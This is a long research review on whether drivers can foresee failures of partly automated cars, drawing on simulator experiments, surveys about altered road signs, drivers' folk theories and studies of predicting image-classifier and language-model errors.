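In the mildest failure that the researchers repeated, the error ω was 0.30 degrees (0.0052 radians) per second. This put the car about 2 cm off course after one second and 19 cm after three, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary wandering within a lane. In the most severe failure, ω was 5.73 degrees per second, and the car was about 40 cm off course after one second. The researchers introduced each error smoothly over half a second, so the driver felt no jolt.

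Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error they see over time and act once the total is large enough, so a small error has to last longer than a large one before they respond. This would explain why drivers did not react after a fixed time or at a fixed distance from the edge. Response times also varied more when the failure was mild, and more of the overall variation came from differences between one driver's trials than from differences between drivers.

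The drivers went off the road in only 0.25% of trials, but the conditions were very favourable. There was no traffic, they looked ahead with their hands on the wheel, and every one of the 192 trials contained an error, though some were negligible. The researchers used these results to estimate what would happen on British roads if a system stopped steering in a bend. The car would leave its lane after 1.6 seconds at 60 mph on a typical rural bend, and after 2.7 seconds at 70 mph on a motorway bend. They calculated from a model that more than 75% of such failures would end with the car out of its lane if surprise delayed drivers by one more second, a figure taken from research on takeovers with a warning.

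### Thirty-one drivers in the oncoming lane

A later experiment did surprise its drivers. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023), 32 people drove along a simulated German country road with a Level 2 system. The researchers modelled the system's behaviour on test drives with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. It drove 8.7 km without a mistake, through several bends, and then reached a bend with a 190-metre radius that it could not follow.

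The cause was a rule and not a gap in training. UN regulations limited the sideways acceleration that the system could use to 3 m/s². A car can follow a bend of radius R with sideways acceleration a at a speed of at most

v = √(a × R) = √(3 × 190) ≈ 24 m/s,

or about 86 km/h. Above that speed the car runs wide, at first only slightly. At 90 km/h, for example, the bend requires about 3.3 m/s², and the shortfall would carry the car outwards by about 15 cm in the first second and 60 cm after two.

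One person had switched to steering by hand. The other 31 all ended up in the oncoming lane, and an approaching car was about 140 metres away when they crossed the line. They said afterwards that they had realised they needed to act when their own car was near or crossing the centre line. The system's warning came 0.35 seconds after the crossing, too late to help.

At that moment, 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. On average, their hands began to move 0.37 seconds after the car crossed the line and took another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering. The cars spent an average of 1.9 seconds and 40 metres in the wrong lane. Drivers who had used such systems before and had read a sheet about this system's limits spent about as long in the wrong lane as the others. With 16 people in each group,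 however, the study could have missed a modest difference.

These drivers had left themselves no time to react because they did not expect the system to fail in this bend, although they were not slow once they saw the danger. The drivers in Leeds, by contrast, were waiting for a failure in every trial. The one person who steered by hand may not have predicted this failure either. That driver had little confidence in such systems generally, and would presumably also have steered by hand through a bend that the system could handle.

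This failure resulted from the car's speed and the sharpness of the bend, unlike the planners' errors at the Boston intersection. A driver who knew about the limit could have slowed down beforehand, but the car did not show the radius of the bend or the speed at which the system would run wide.

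## Are failures at obstacles or at layouts harder to foresee?

The drivers who crossed into the oncoming lane did not expect the system to fail in a bend, and most of those who hit the garbage bag or the dummy car near Gothenburg did not expect it to fail at an obstacle. We cannot tell from these experiments which kind of failure is harder to foresee, because they differed in their cars, their roads and what the drivers knew beforehand. For a fair comparison, the same people would need to predict one system's failures while researchers varied obstacles and layouts separately. No such experiment appears to exist, and the closest substitute is a survey about a stop sign and a road surface.

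### An altered stop sign and an altered road

In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 American car owners four pictures online: a stop sign, the same sign with an altered surface, a local road, and the same road with a dirty-looking patch on it. Security researchers had designed both alterations to mislead driving software. The software may fail to recognise the altered sign, and the patch may make it misjudge where the lane runs. Participants were not told the purpose or possible effects of the alterations.

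For each picture, participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), that they could see the stop sign or lane lines, that current AI would recognise them, and that a human driver and the AI would each drive safely there. They gave both altered pictures lower ratings than the originals, so they had noticed a difference. They thought the AI would be worse than they were at recognising the altered stop sign, but about as good at finding the lane lines on the altered road. They also doubted more that the AI would drive safely past the altered sign than over the altered road, although their doubts about the two unaltered scenes had been similar to each other.

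Participants therefore overestimated the AI more on the road than on the sign, but the difference was modest. Zhang and colleagues tested whether altering the road changed the gap between human and AI ratings by a different amount than altering the sign did. Their test statistics (F = 15.22 for recognition and 8.95 for safe driving) correspond to differences of √(15.22/100) ≈ 0.39 and √(8.95/100) ≈ 0.30 standard deviations. Even with the altered sign, the AI's average rating stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

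Some of the difference in recognition may come from the wording. For the road, participants rated their own recognition by whether the picture showed the lane lines "clearly", but rated the AI's by whether it would detect them. Someone who could barely make out the lines would have rated themselves lower, but not the AI. The statements about stop signs and safe driving had no such mismatch, and the difference was smaller for safe driving.

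Attacks on stop signs were also well known among researchers. A participant who had heard of one might have doubted the AI for that reason, not because failures at signs are easier to foresee. The survey had no question about this. Eighty of the 100 participants had no degree or job in computing, so the effect may have been small.

The altered sign also looked odd, whereas the patch looked like something drivers often see. Several people who later watched a video of the road thought the patch was ice. The two road pictures differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck. The survey used only one sign and one road, so we can't tell from it whether other signs and roads would give the same result, no matter how many people took part.

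The pictures are also imperfect examples of an obstacle and a layout, because a stop sign does not block the car's path and the patch did not change the shape of the road. The patch is closer to a layout problem, since the software fails by misjudging the lane.

After rating the pictures, each participant watched one of two simulated drives, and the pattern reversed. In the road video, the car swerved and hit an oncoming truck, and 28 of the 43 viewers blamed a problem with the AI. In the other video, the car overshot a stop sign, but 54 of the 57 viewers wrote that it had stopped there. People can overlook a failure at a sign even after it has happened. However, the videos tested whether people noticed a failure, not whether they could predict one, and only the road video ended in a crash.

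### Eleven kinds of road sign

A later study suggests that people may not foresee failures at signs at all. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 166 people in the United States, who rated on a seven-point scale how well they themselves and "current AI technology" would recognise road signs. The study used two pictures of each of 11 signs, including stop, yield, lane reduction and roundabout signs. Each picture came in four versions: the original, one with a barely visible alteration, one with a visible alteration, and one with its pixels scrambled.

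| Version | Average rating, self and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Barely visible alteration | 6.16 |
| Visible alteration | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Across all versions, participants rated the AI slightly below themselves (5.18 versus 5.33), and the gap did not differ significantly between versions. They expected the AI to fail only where they could not read the sign either. If the ratings count as predictions of failure, participants were practically insensitive to the alterations.

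Participants also expected the signs they considered important for safety to be easier to recognise, both for themselves and for the AI. Garcia and colleagues point out that recognition software does not prioritise stop signs. A driver who assumes that it does will be least suspicious of mistakes at safety-critical signs.

The two studies disagree about whether people rate the AI lower when a sign has been altered. Participants in the later study rated 88 pictures twice, which took 55 minutes on average, and some may have answered whether they themselves recognised the sign. Zhang and colleagues showed so few pictures that the altered sign must have stood out. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, Zhang and colleagues' result for a single stop sign is weak evidence that people foresee failures at objects.

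Both studies also assume that the AI fails on the altered pictures. This is true of the software the alterations were designed to fool, but a commercial car captures many images of a sign as it approaches and may have the sign on a stored map. A participant who expected such a car to read the sign correctly may have been right.

### Why layouts might mislead people more

It is still plausible that people foresee layout failures less well than obstacle failures. People judge danger largely by what they can see ahead, so an obstacle puts them on guard, while a road they could easily drive themselves does not. But a planner that learned from recordings may depend on having trained on that road or similar ones, so it can fail where a person sees no reason for concern.

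There is fair evidence that visible objects, particularly people, affect how dangerous a road seems. In the German dashcam study, the number of people in a street scene helped predict how risky it looked. A small workshop on automated driving had a similar result. In Madadi, van Nes and colleagues' *Image-based assessment of road network readiness for automated driving* (2018), seven to ten experts judged each of 40 photographs, half of roads and half of intersections, on whether it would be safe to allow automated driving there. They answered yes 79% of the time for the 14 roads listed as carrying only cars and trucks, and 31% of the time for the six that pedestrians and cyclists also used.

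These six were mostly access streets, so the experts may have been reacting partly to the road itself. The presence of pedestrians and cyclists made no significant difference at the intersections, but 19 of the 20 intersections had them, so the comparison is weak. The experts could also recognise a difficult layout. They voted six to two against one intersection, and all six comments on it mentioned its directions and complexity.

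Members of the public also think of layouts. For Jansen, Colley and colleagues' *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (2024), 22 people uploaded videos of scenes they thought would challenge an automated car. Most showed large intersections, several pedestrians or cyclists, or both. The sample was small, and half of the participants were college students. Some people also uploaded ordinary motorway driving, perhaps to see what the website would do with it. Still, people evidently do not regard every layout as safe, so the argument can apply only to layouts that look easy.

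Some layouts where planners fail do look ordinary. Few drivers would worry about the slight bend in Pittsburgh where planners that had not trained there left the road. But obstacles can look just as ordinary. A driver would have no reason to expect the software to fail at a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat, or at one of the clearly visible obstacles that two driving models missed in the *Fail2Drive* tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues.

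A driver can see an obstacle such as a hay bale and wonder whether the car will brake, whereas a slight bend gives her no particular moment to question what the car will do. Seeing the obstacle may help her notice a failure in time even if she did not predict it. But it did not help the drivers near Gothenburg who watched the road and still expected the car to deal with the object.

The tests with held-out places showed that planners depend on the layouts in their training data, but planners also depend on familiar obstacles. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recurring patterns in the simulator and have no general concept of obstacles, road users or drivable space. If they are right, this weakness is no reason to expect layouts to cause more surprises than obstacles.

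### What drivers already know

Drivers already know about some layout problems. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the AAA Foundation, a road-safety research body, questioned 90 people who had never driven with a Level 2 feature. They first learned about Cadillac's Super Cruise, a real Level 2 feature presented under an invented name, from a booklet, a video or a demonstration. They then answered questions about which situations it would handle, drove with it for about 31 miles on a motorway, and answered many of the same questions again.

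*Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) reports that, after training, most people knew the feature did not work where lane markings were badly faded, or in heavy rain or snow. But a majority wrongly thought the car would probably or definitely avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly braked hard, or if it was approaching a slow-moving motorcycle.

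Drivers understood a problem with the road but missed two problems with things in the car's path, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. The training may explain part of this result, because it covered the feature's limitations. It is also much easier to agree that faded markings cause trouble than to recognise, at speed, that the markings ahead have become too faint. And a braking car and a motorcycle are ordinary sights, which makes them more like the slight bend than like a wall across the road.

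Perhaps more people know that a car needs lane markings than know which objects it has trouble with. Drivers probably expect trouble at roadworks for similar reasons, but there is less evidence for this.

The evidence fits the idea that people miss failures that have no obvious cue, whether the cause is an obstacle or a layout. It does not support a general rule that layouts are harder to foresee. A simulator experiment on takeovers in *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) separates failures with external cues from failures without them. Layouts might still be harder on average if fewer of their failures come with a cue, but nobody has counted how many do.

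### Roadworks belong to both categories

A construction site blocks part of the road and changes where cars should drive. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), a pair of simulator studies, uses such a site as its final test. After about 19 minutes of driving, the car approaches a barricade in its lane, with a crane behind it. A sign 50 metres ahead sets a 10 km/h limit. The system neither brakes nor changes lanes. A driver might expect a failure because of the barricade, the sign or the closed lane, and we could not tell which from a correct prediction alone.

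The category a person would choose for a failure may also not match its cause inside the system. The PlanT 2.0 planner swerved for construction cones even when the site was in the opposite lane. To someone in the car, this would look like a mistake about the road, but the planner was reacting to an object. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of obstacles would probably reduce the problem. Researchers comparing obstacles with layouts therefore have to define both by what they change in the scene, not by what goes wrong inside the system.

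### An experiment that could decide the matter

The experiment would need to vary both factors at once. In a driving simulator, each scene would contain either a familiar or an unfamiliar obstacle for the planner under test, on either a familiar or an unusual layout:

| | Familiar layout | Unusual layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar obstacle** | Parked car on a straight road | Parked car on a sharply rippled road |
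| **Unfamiliar obstacle** | Hay bale on a straight road | Hay bale on a sharply rippled road |

The paired routes in *Fail2Drive* could supply many of the obstacles, and existing methods for bending recorded roads could supply the layouts. Cases with both an unfamiliar obstacle and an unusual layout would represent construction sites and show whether the combination is harder to judge than the separate effects suggest.

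The planner would first drive every scene with nobody able to intervene, because a takeover hides what would have happened. The researchers would then choose 20 scenes where the planner failed and 20 where it didn't from each of the four groups. Without this balance, if the planner failed in 70% of the scenes with an unusual layout and 30% of those with an unfamiliar obstacle, someone who always predicted failure would be right far more often about layouts. The groups should also match in how long the difficulty is visible and how serious the failures are. Otherwise, a crash in one group and an overshot stop sign in another could produce the kind of difference that Zhang and colleagues' videos did.

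Participants would start by watching the planner drive ordinary routes, so that everyone had the same experience of it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people similarly watched videos of a trained policy (a program that has learned to choose actions) in its training environment, then answered questions about how it would perform under different conditions.

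In the main part, each clip would stop a few seconds before the possible failure, and participants would give the probability that the planner was about to fail. Each person should see only some of the 160 clips, because Garcia and colleagues suspect that their long survey tired people. Using many scenes matters more than recruiting thousands of people, because the aim is to learn about obstacles and layouts in general.

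The scoring has to separate sensitivity from general pessimism. DeGuzman and Donmez scored the two separately in a survey of 102 owners and 262 non-owners of driver assistance systems. The owners did not know the systems' limits any better, but they were more inclined to credit the systems with abilities. The following invented results show why the distinction matters here:

| Scenes | Failures predicted | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
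|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Unusual layouts, first possibility | 50% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Unusual layouts, second possibility | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |

In both versions of the layout results, people fail to foresee half of the failures, compared with a fifth at obstacles. In the first version, they can tell scenes where the system will fail from scenes where it will succeed as well as they can with obstacles, but they are less suspicious of roads in general. Telling them to be warier would help them catch more failures but also cause more false alarms. Only the second version would show that layout failures are harder to distinguish from successes. In that version, people can hardly tell the two kinds of scene apart, and more suspicion would mainly make them expect failures everywhere.

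Researchers could also test the explanation by having a separate group rate how difficult each scene would be to drive and how dangerous it looks. If failures at layouts are harder to foresee because roads tend to look easy, the difference in sensitivity should shrink when researchers compare bends and obstacles that people find equally unremarkable. If it doesn't, something else about layouts must make them hard to judge.

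Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other planners, since one may depend on cones and another on warning signs. Even then, because the experiment matches failure rates, it would not show which kind of failure surprises drivers more often on real roads. That also depends on how often cars encounter each kind of scene and how often they fail in it.

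## Judging the machine by what people find hard

A supervising driver can't inspect her car's software, so to judge whether it will cope with the next junction she has to rely on her mental model, her beliefs about how the system works. Few owners know much about lidar or planning software, so these beliefs must come from somewhere else. One source is experience with similar equipment. For example, a driver may expect a new system to behave like the cruise control in an old car. Another source is the driver's knowledge of herself. Mersinger and Chaparro (2022), in *Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Crashes*, argue that drivers may predict what the car will do by asking what they would do in its place.

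This is anthropomorphic reasoning. The driver need not believe that the car has feelings, only that it will make much the same decisions on the road as a person. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) uses a similar term, "cognitive anthropomorphism", for expecting AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. Applied to failures, the reasoning goes like this:

1. This situation would be hard for me.
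2. The car drives much as I do.
3. So this situation will be hard for the car.

The same reasoning can lead people to assume that a self-driving system will handle whatever they find easy. For someone who is supposed to be supervising, this is more dangerous than assuming it will struggle with what they find hard. Mersinger and Chaparro give the example of a fire truck that partly blocks the lane. A human driver would stop or go around it and would never consider driving straight on. But Tesla's manual warned that its cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles at speeds above 50 mph, and several partly automated cars have hit parked fire trucks. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how many drivers reason this way or whether the drivers in those crashes did.

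### Is the car like its driver?

People are not very good at judging how hard a driving task is, even for themselves. Mersinger and Chaparro point out that seeing an object and steering around it feels simple because people don't notice most of what their brains are doing. People may also confuse how hard a task is with how bad a mistake would be. Stopping for a pedestrian in daylight is easy, for example, but a driver may judge it to be hard because the pedestrian makes the scene look risky.

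Planners trained on human driving tend to do what a person would do in common situations, but they may rely on different cues to do it. In a review of research on how people and machines apply what they have learned to new cases, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) mention networks that may "recognize" cows by the green background. Such a network could do well on photographs of farms and fail on a cow on a beach, which no person would find difficult. PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones was a similar fault. Uneventful trips on ordinary roads appear to confirm the belief that the car drives as a person does, but these are the situations where the driver has the least need to predict a failure.

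A self-driving car may not fail even in a situation that is hard for both people and machines. A person who finds fog difficult slows down, and a system may do the same or hand back control. Direct comparisons of what is difficult for people and for machines would help, but in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had mostly estimated the two separately, and proposed an experiment to measure both under the same conditions.

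### Where the shortcut works

Asking "would this be hard for me?" is a good way to predict when a self-driving system will fail if the same thing causes trouble for the person and the machine. Fog is the clearest example, because cameras and eyes both depend on visible light, so a stopped van is hidden from both. The crashes in sun glare and dust that NHTSA reviewed fit this pattern. The question is less reliable for a car with radar, which works much better than eyes in fog.

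Heavy traffic is a weaker case because more road users mean more possible events for both a planner and a person to anticipate. The studies by Hecker and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues linked failures to dense traffic. But slow, dense traffic on a motorway can be relatively easy for a machine, and some early Level 3 systems worked only in traffic jams. A driver therefore has to distinguish a crowded city junction from a queue of cars all moving the same way.

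According to a 2017 list of intended conditions, which Mersinger and Chaparro reproduce, Tesla's assistance system was not meant for bad weather with poor visibility, winding roads with sharp curves, or city streets where traffic constantly changes. An owner who had never read the list could have guessed all three by thinking about where she had to concentrate when driving. The list is now out of date, because Tesla's current system is also built for city streets. It describes what the maker intended but gives no failure rates.

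The shortcut can also produce false alarms. A person pulling out of a driveway between parked cars can't see who is coming and may expect the system to have the same problem, although a camera or radar mounted further forward may already have detected a pedestrian. This mistake is usually harmless, but the reverse mistake, trusting the system to handle a fire truck or a hay bale in plain view, can be fatal. The shortcut doesn't help people avoid it because these scenes are easy for a person.

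### What drivers say about their cars

Researchers call people's informal explanations of how a system works "folk theories". For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of them Tesla drivers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. The owners described what their cars did and why. All had owned the car for at least six months.

Some drivers attributed human limits to the car. One thought that too many cars and pedestrians overloaded it, so that "it senses everything and it will stop". Another said that at complex junctions the car tries to figure out which way to go and sometimes commits to the wrong road. A third, who had driven across empty stretches of Montana and North Dakota, concluded that the system needs stimulation, because "if it doesn't have enough input, it just can't keep going".

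Other explanations were about what the car can detect. One driver's car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. These examples fit a theory about kinds of object better than the theory about size that Perry and Ammari describe, because the boxes and potholes were large too. Another driver said that the car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Perry and Ammari interpret both drivers as imagining that the car has a library of known objects and cannot see anything else.

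The drivers used human words such as "see" and "hesitate", but they did not always reason as if the car were a person. The library theory isn't anthropomorphic, since no human driver ignores a box because it is not a cone. It is also closer than the overload theory to what researchers have found in some planners. Another driver credited the car with a more than human ability, believing it could detect hidden pedestrians that he could not see himself. A driver who said that his car stopped at the crest of a hill because it "couldn't see" the road beyond may have just been using a convenient way to describe the camera's field of view, and his explanation may well be correct.

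A wrong theory can still give correct predictions in the situations that inspired it. A driver who thinks that crowds overload the car will expect trouble in a crowd, and will often be right. The car probably has trouble there because its planner finds no path that it rates as safe among so many moving people, or because it forecasts some of their movements badly. But a driver who thinks that the car fails only in crowds has no reason to worry about a single chain across an empty road.

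Thalmann and Schulz's review suggests why drivers settle on rules like the one about cones. In experiments on learning categories, people tend to start with a simple rule, and some keep it even when no simple rule fits. A rule about cones is easy to remember and apply, but a driver who has seen the car avoid cones and hit a box can't tell whether colour, shape, position or the car's speed made the difference.

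Several of the drivers had experienced "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason, and they could only guess at the cause. One wondered whether the front camera had mistaken something for a hole, and another suspected the shadows of overpasses. People do not normally brake this way, so a driver cannot explain it by asking "what would make me brake here?"

The interviews show which ideas drivers have, but not how well those ideas predict failures. Perry and Ammari did not ask anyone to predict what a car would do and then check the prediction. The drivers were also recalling events, and people remember the occasions that surprised them. Ten of the twelve Tesla drivers had a beta version of Full Self-Driving, and later versions may behave differently.

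### Explaining a car by its goals

People usually explain what someone did by giving a purpose. They say, for example, that she opened the fridge because she wanted milk. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expects it to do what would serve those goals. If people take this stance towards self-driving cars, they have a ready way to predict what the cars will do, but they are assuming that the cars are competent.

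In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) tested whether people see purpose in driverless cars. They showed 49 people in Sweden pictures of a car in eight situations, such as giving way at a crossing, with a short description of each. The car had a driver at the wheel for 26 participants and an empty driver's seat for the other 23. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the behaviour as about equally intentional with a driver (4.32) and without one (4.42). Their ratings of its possible causes were also similar in almost every comparison.

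However, participants agreed with each other less about the driverless car. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, their ratings of intention scored 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without. Their ratings of whether someone or something in the surroundings had caused the behaviour scored 0.64 with a driver and −0.10 without, which shows no sign of agreement about the driverless car. A supervising driver has to make a similar judgement about what the car is responding to. But the −0.10 is very uncertain because there were only eight situations, and four of the 23 participants had not noticed that the car was driverless.

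A larger project used moving scenes. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, with one car in blue. In one, the blue car brakes hard when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, just before a child follows it. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations. The researchers told half of them that the blue car was self-driving and called it simply a car for the rest. Participants then wrote four things about each animation:

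| What they wrote | The researchers' term |
|---|---|
| What the blue car did | Descriptive |
| Why it did this and not something else to reach its goal | Teleological |
| How the scene influenced it | Mechanistic |
| What changes to the scene would have made it act differently | Counterfactual |

In the second study, 382 other people each rated 13 of these explanations for one animation, excluding plain descriptions. They judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how satisfying, complete and trustworthy it was. The explanations and ratings form a public dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

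Participants rated the teleological explanations significantly higher than the counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good and trustworthy people found an explanation was how much it seemed to refer to goals. People referred to mental states just as often when they believed the car was driving itself. Together with the Swedish results, this is good evidence that people explain automated and human driving in much the same way.

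The blue car in the animations behaved sensibly, slowing where its view was blocked and waiting where it had to, so explaining its behaviour by goals was bound to work. That people could do this is not evidence that they can predict when a self-driving system will fail. Goals are useful for prediction because they stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who wants to get home will take another route if the usual road is closed. But a self-driving system fails when its behaviour stops serving the goal. No goal explains why TransFuser++ planned to continue at full speed towards a vehicle that it had correctly detected blocking the road. A driver who assumes that the car wants to avoid crashes and that it can see the vehicle will expect it to stop.

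Predicting such a failure is closer to the counterfactual task, because the driver has to know which features of the scene the car's behaviour depends on. This was also the task participants found hardest to complete. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had an average of 25 teleological explanations per animation but only 21 counterfactual ones. For instance, some people could not think of any change that would have made a car slowing for a sharp turn act differently. The gap is modest, and nobody checked whether the changes people suggested would have altered the car's behaviour.

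### Predicting the mistakes of image classifiers

Outside driving, psychologists have tested more directly whether people can foresee a machine's errors. Most of this work uses image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "accordion" or "toaster". These programs are useful here because researchers know exactly which category they assigned to each picture.

Some unaltered photographs, called natural adversarial images, fool many classifiers. A classifier may label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments to test whether people with no special knowledge can anticipate such errors. In the first, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would classify correctly and which they would not. In the next three, they could also predict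 how the machine would misclassify a picture, so they were doing more than picking out atypical examples. In the fifth, they succeeded when the pictures appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is somewhat closer to supervising a machine. *When will AI misclassify?* concludes that ordinary people can sense how easy or hard a natural image is to classify.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants saw 89 photographs, each with two possible labels, and chose the one that they thought the classifier had given. When the classifier had made a mistake, the options were its wrong answer and the correct one. When it had been right, they were the correct answer and the category that it most often confused with it. Forty people did this without any explanation of how the classifier worked. Converted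 from log-odds into percentages, the statistical model that Folke and colleagues fitted gives these results for a typical participant:

| Photograph | Correctly predicted the classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% |
| Natural adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% |

Guessing would have given 50% in every row. Participants did far worse than that on the mistakes because they usually expected the correct answer.

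The two results are compatible if people have some ability to recognise a difficult picture but rarely suspect a failure unless someone asks about failures. Folke and colleagues' participants had a hit rate of about 26% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.3, well above zero. Their main problem was a very high threshold for predicting an error. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the wrong labels differed between the two kinds of picture. A classifier's actual mistake may look more plausible to a person than a label it merely tends to confuse with the right one, and this alone would produce more hits than false alarms.

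How well people predict a machine's mistakes also depends on whether the mistakes have a visible reason. In the first of eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people looked at 48 artificial images that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a pinwheel or a bagel, and chose between the classifier's label and a label from another of the images. Across the eight experiments, people could anticipate the machine's answers. But in one experiment in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the images resembled television static, and people agreed with the classifiers no more often than chance. If the same holds on the road, a driver might foresee that a car will mistake a plastic bag for a rock, but not that its response to roadworks depends on a warning sign.

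### A theory of projection

People may expect a machine to answer correctly because they assume it thinks as they do. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical theory. In this theory, a person first projects her own beliefs onto the AI, so if a picture looks like a toaster to her, she expects the AI to call it a toaster. When she receives evidence of how the AI reached its answer, she compares it with the reasons she would have given. The more similar they are, the more she expects the AI to share her answer.

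In their experiment, the evidence was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. Let x be the picture, c a possible label and e the map. The person's updated belief that the classifier chose c is

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x).

The last term is her expectation before she sees the map. The term before it measures how well the map fits label c, and the theory sets it to

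p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)],

where s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the map and the regions that people would mark themselves to justify that label. The number λ determines how quickly the fit declines as the similarity falls. The exponential form comes from a long-standing finding in psychology that people transfer what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become less alike.

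Suppose that a person is 70% sure that the classifier answered "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 30%. The map highlights a feather in the corner. Its similarity to the regions that she would mark for "toaster" is 0.4, and for "quill" 0.8. With λ = 5, the map favours "quill" by a factor of exp(5 × 0.4) ≈ 7.4. The odds for "toaster" fall from 7 to 3 to about 0.32 to 1, and her belief in that answer drops from 70% to 24%. (These numbers are invented.)

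Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory by having one group predict the classifier's answers without maps and another group predict them with maps. Other participants drew the regions they considered important. People without maps expected the classifier to be right in 73% of trials, but it had been right on only 30 of the 89 pictures. For the group with maps, the theory's predictions for each picture correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86).

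The 73% is weaker evidence of projection than it looks. People who believe that modern classifiers are good would also expect correct answers, without assuming that the classifiers think like humans. That expectation was reasonable, because many of the errors were there only because the researchers had deliberately selected pictures that the classifier got wrong. The high correlation is also partly due to the starting beliefs, which came from people who had judged the same pictures without maps. Adding the comparison with people's own reasons is a better test, and it improved the predictions by a small but statistically reliable amount. The theory is therefore a reasonable account of how people interpret evidence about a machine, but the claim that they begin by projecting themselves onto it needs more support.

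The road-sign survey by Garcia and colleagues provides some of that support. As projection predicts, its participants expected the AI to fail only on signs they could not read themselves. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, people doubted the AI more than themselves at an altered stop sign, so people can stop projecting when something prompts them to.

### From one success to the next

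Drivers also judge the car by what they have already seen it do. The best measurements of this kind of inference come from studies of how people judge language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalization function as the rule by which a person who has seen a model get one question right or wrong changes her belief about whether it will get another right.

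Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different one, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral judgement. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Seeing the model correctly answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, gives people no reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small program to predict when a change would occur.

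According to that program, people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). They also seem to rank questions by how hard humans find them. A correct answer to a basic question about colours doesn't change their opinion of a model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong one probably does. This is sensible with people, because someone who fails at something easy will usually fail at something hard. The same ranking leads people to expect that a model which can do something hard can also do something easy, which is not always true of machines. One model worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also followed the positions of players in one football puzzle but failed on another that was almost identical.

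Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

which they then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets the cost of trusting a wrong answer. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever she is more than 50% sure of it, and a value of 99 someone who needs to be 99% sure.

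| Model | Score, 50% sure | Score, 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models tested, came first when mistakes carried little weight and last when they carried a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the effect is tiny. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people were a little over 60% confident in wrong answers, and this figure differed by only one or two percentage points between GPT-4 and Alpaca. With 500 pairs of questions, a gap this small may be due to chance. More importantly, people were too confident in every model's wrong answers. The models are several generations old, but people's beliefs are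 still of interest because the survey questions referred to a language model without naming one.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. They also tended to overestimate the AI's ability relative to their own.

A driver who thinks this way may watch her car get through a crowded junction and conclude that it will easily handle an empty road with a hay bale on it. The junction is much harder for people, but it may be easier for a planner that has learned from thousands of junctions and no hay bales.

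### What would have to be true on the road

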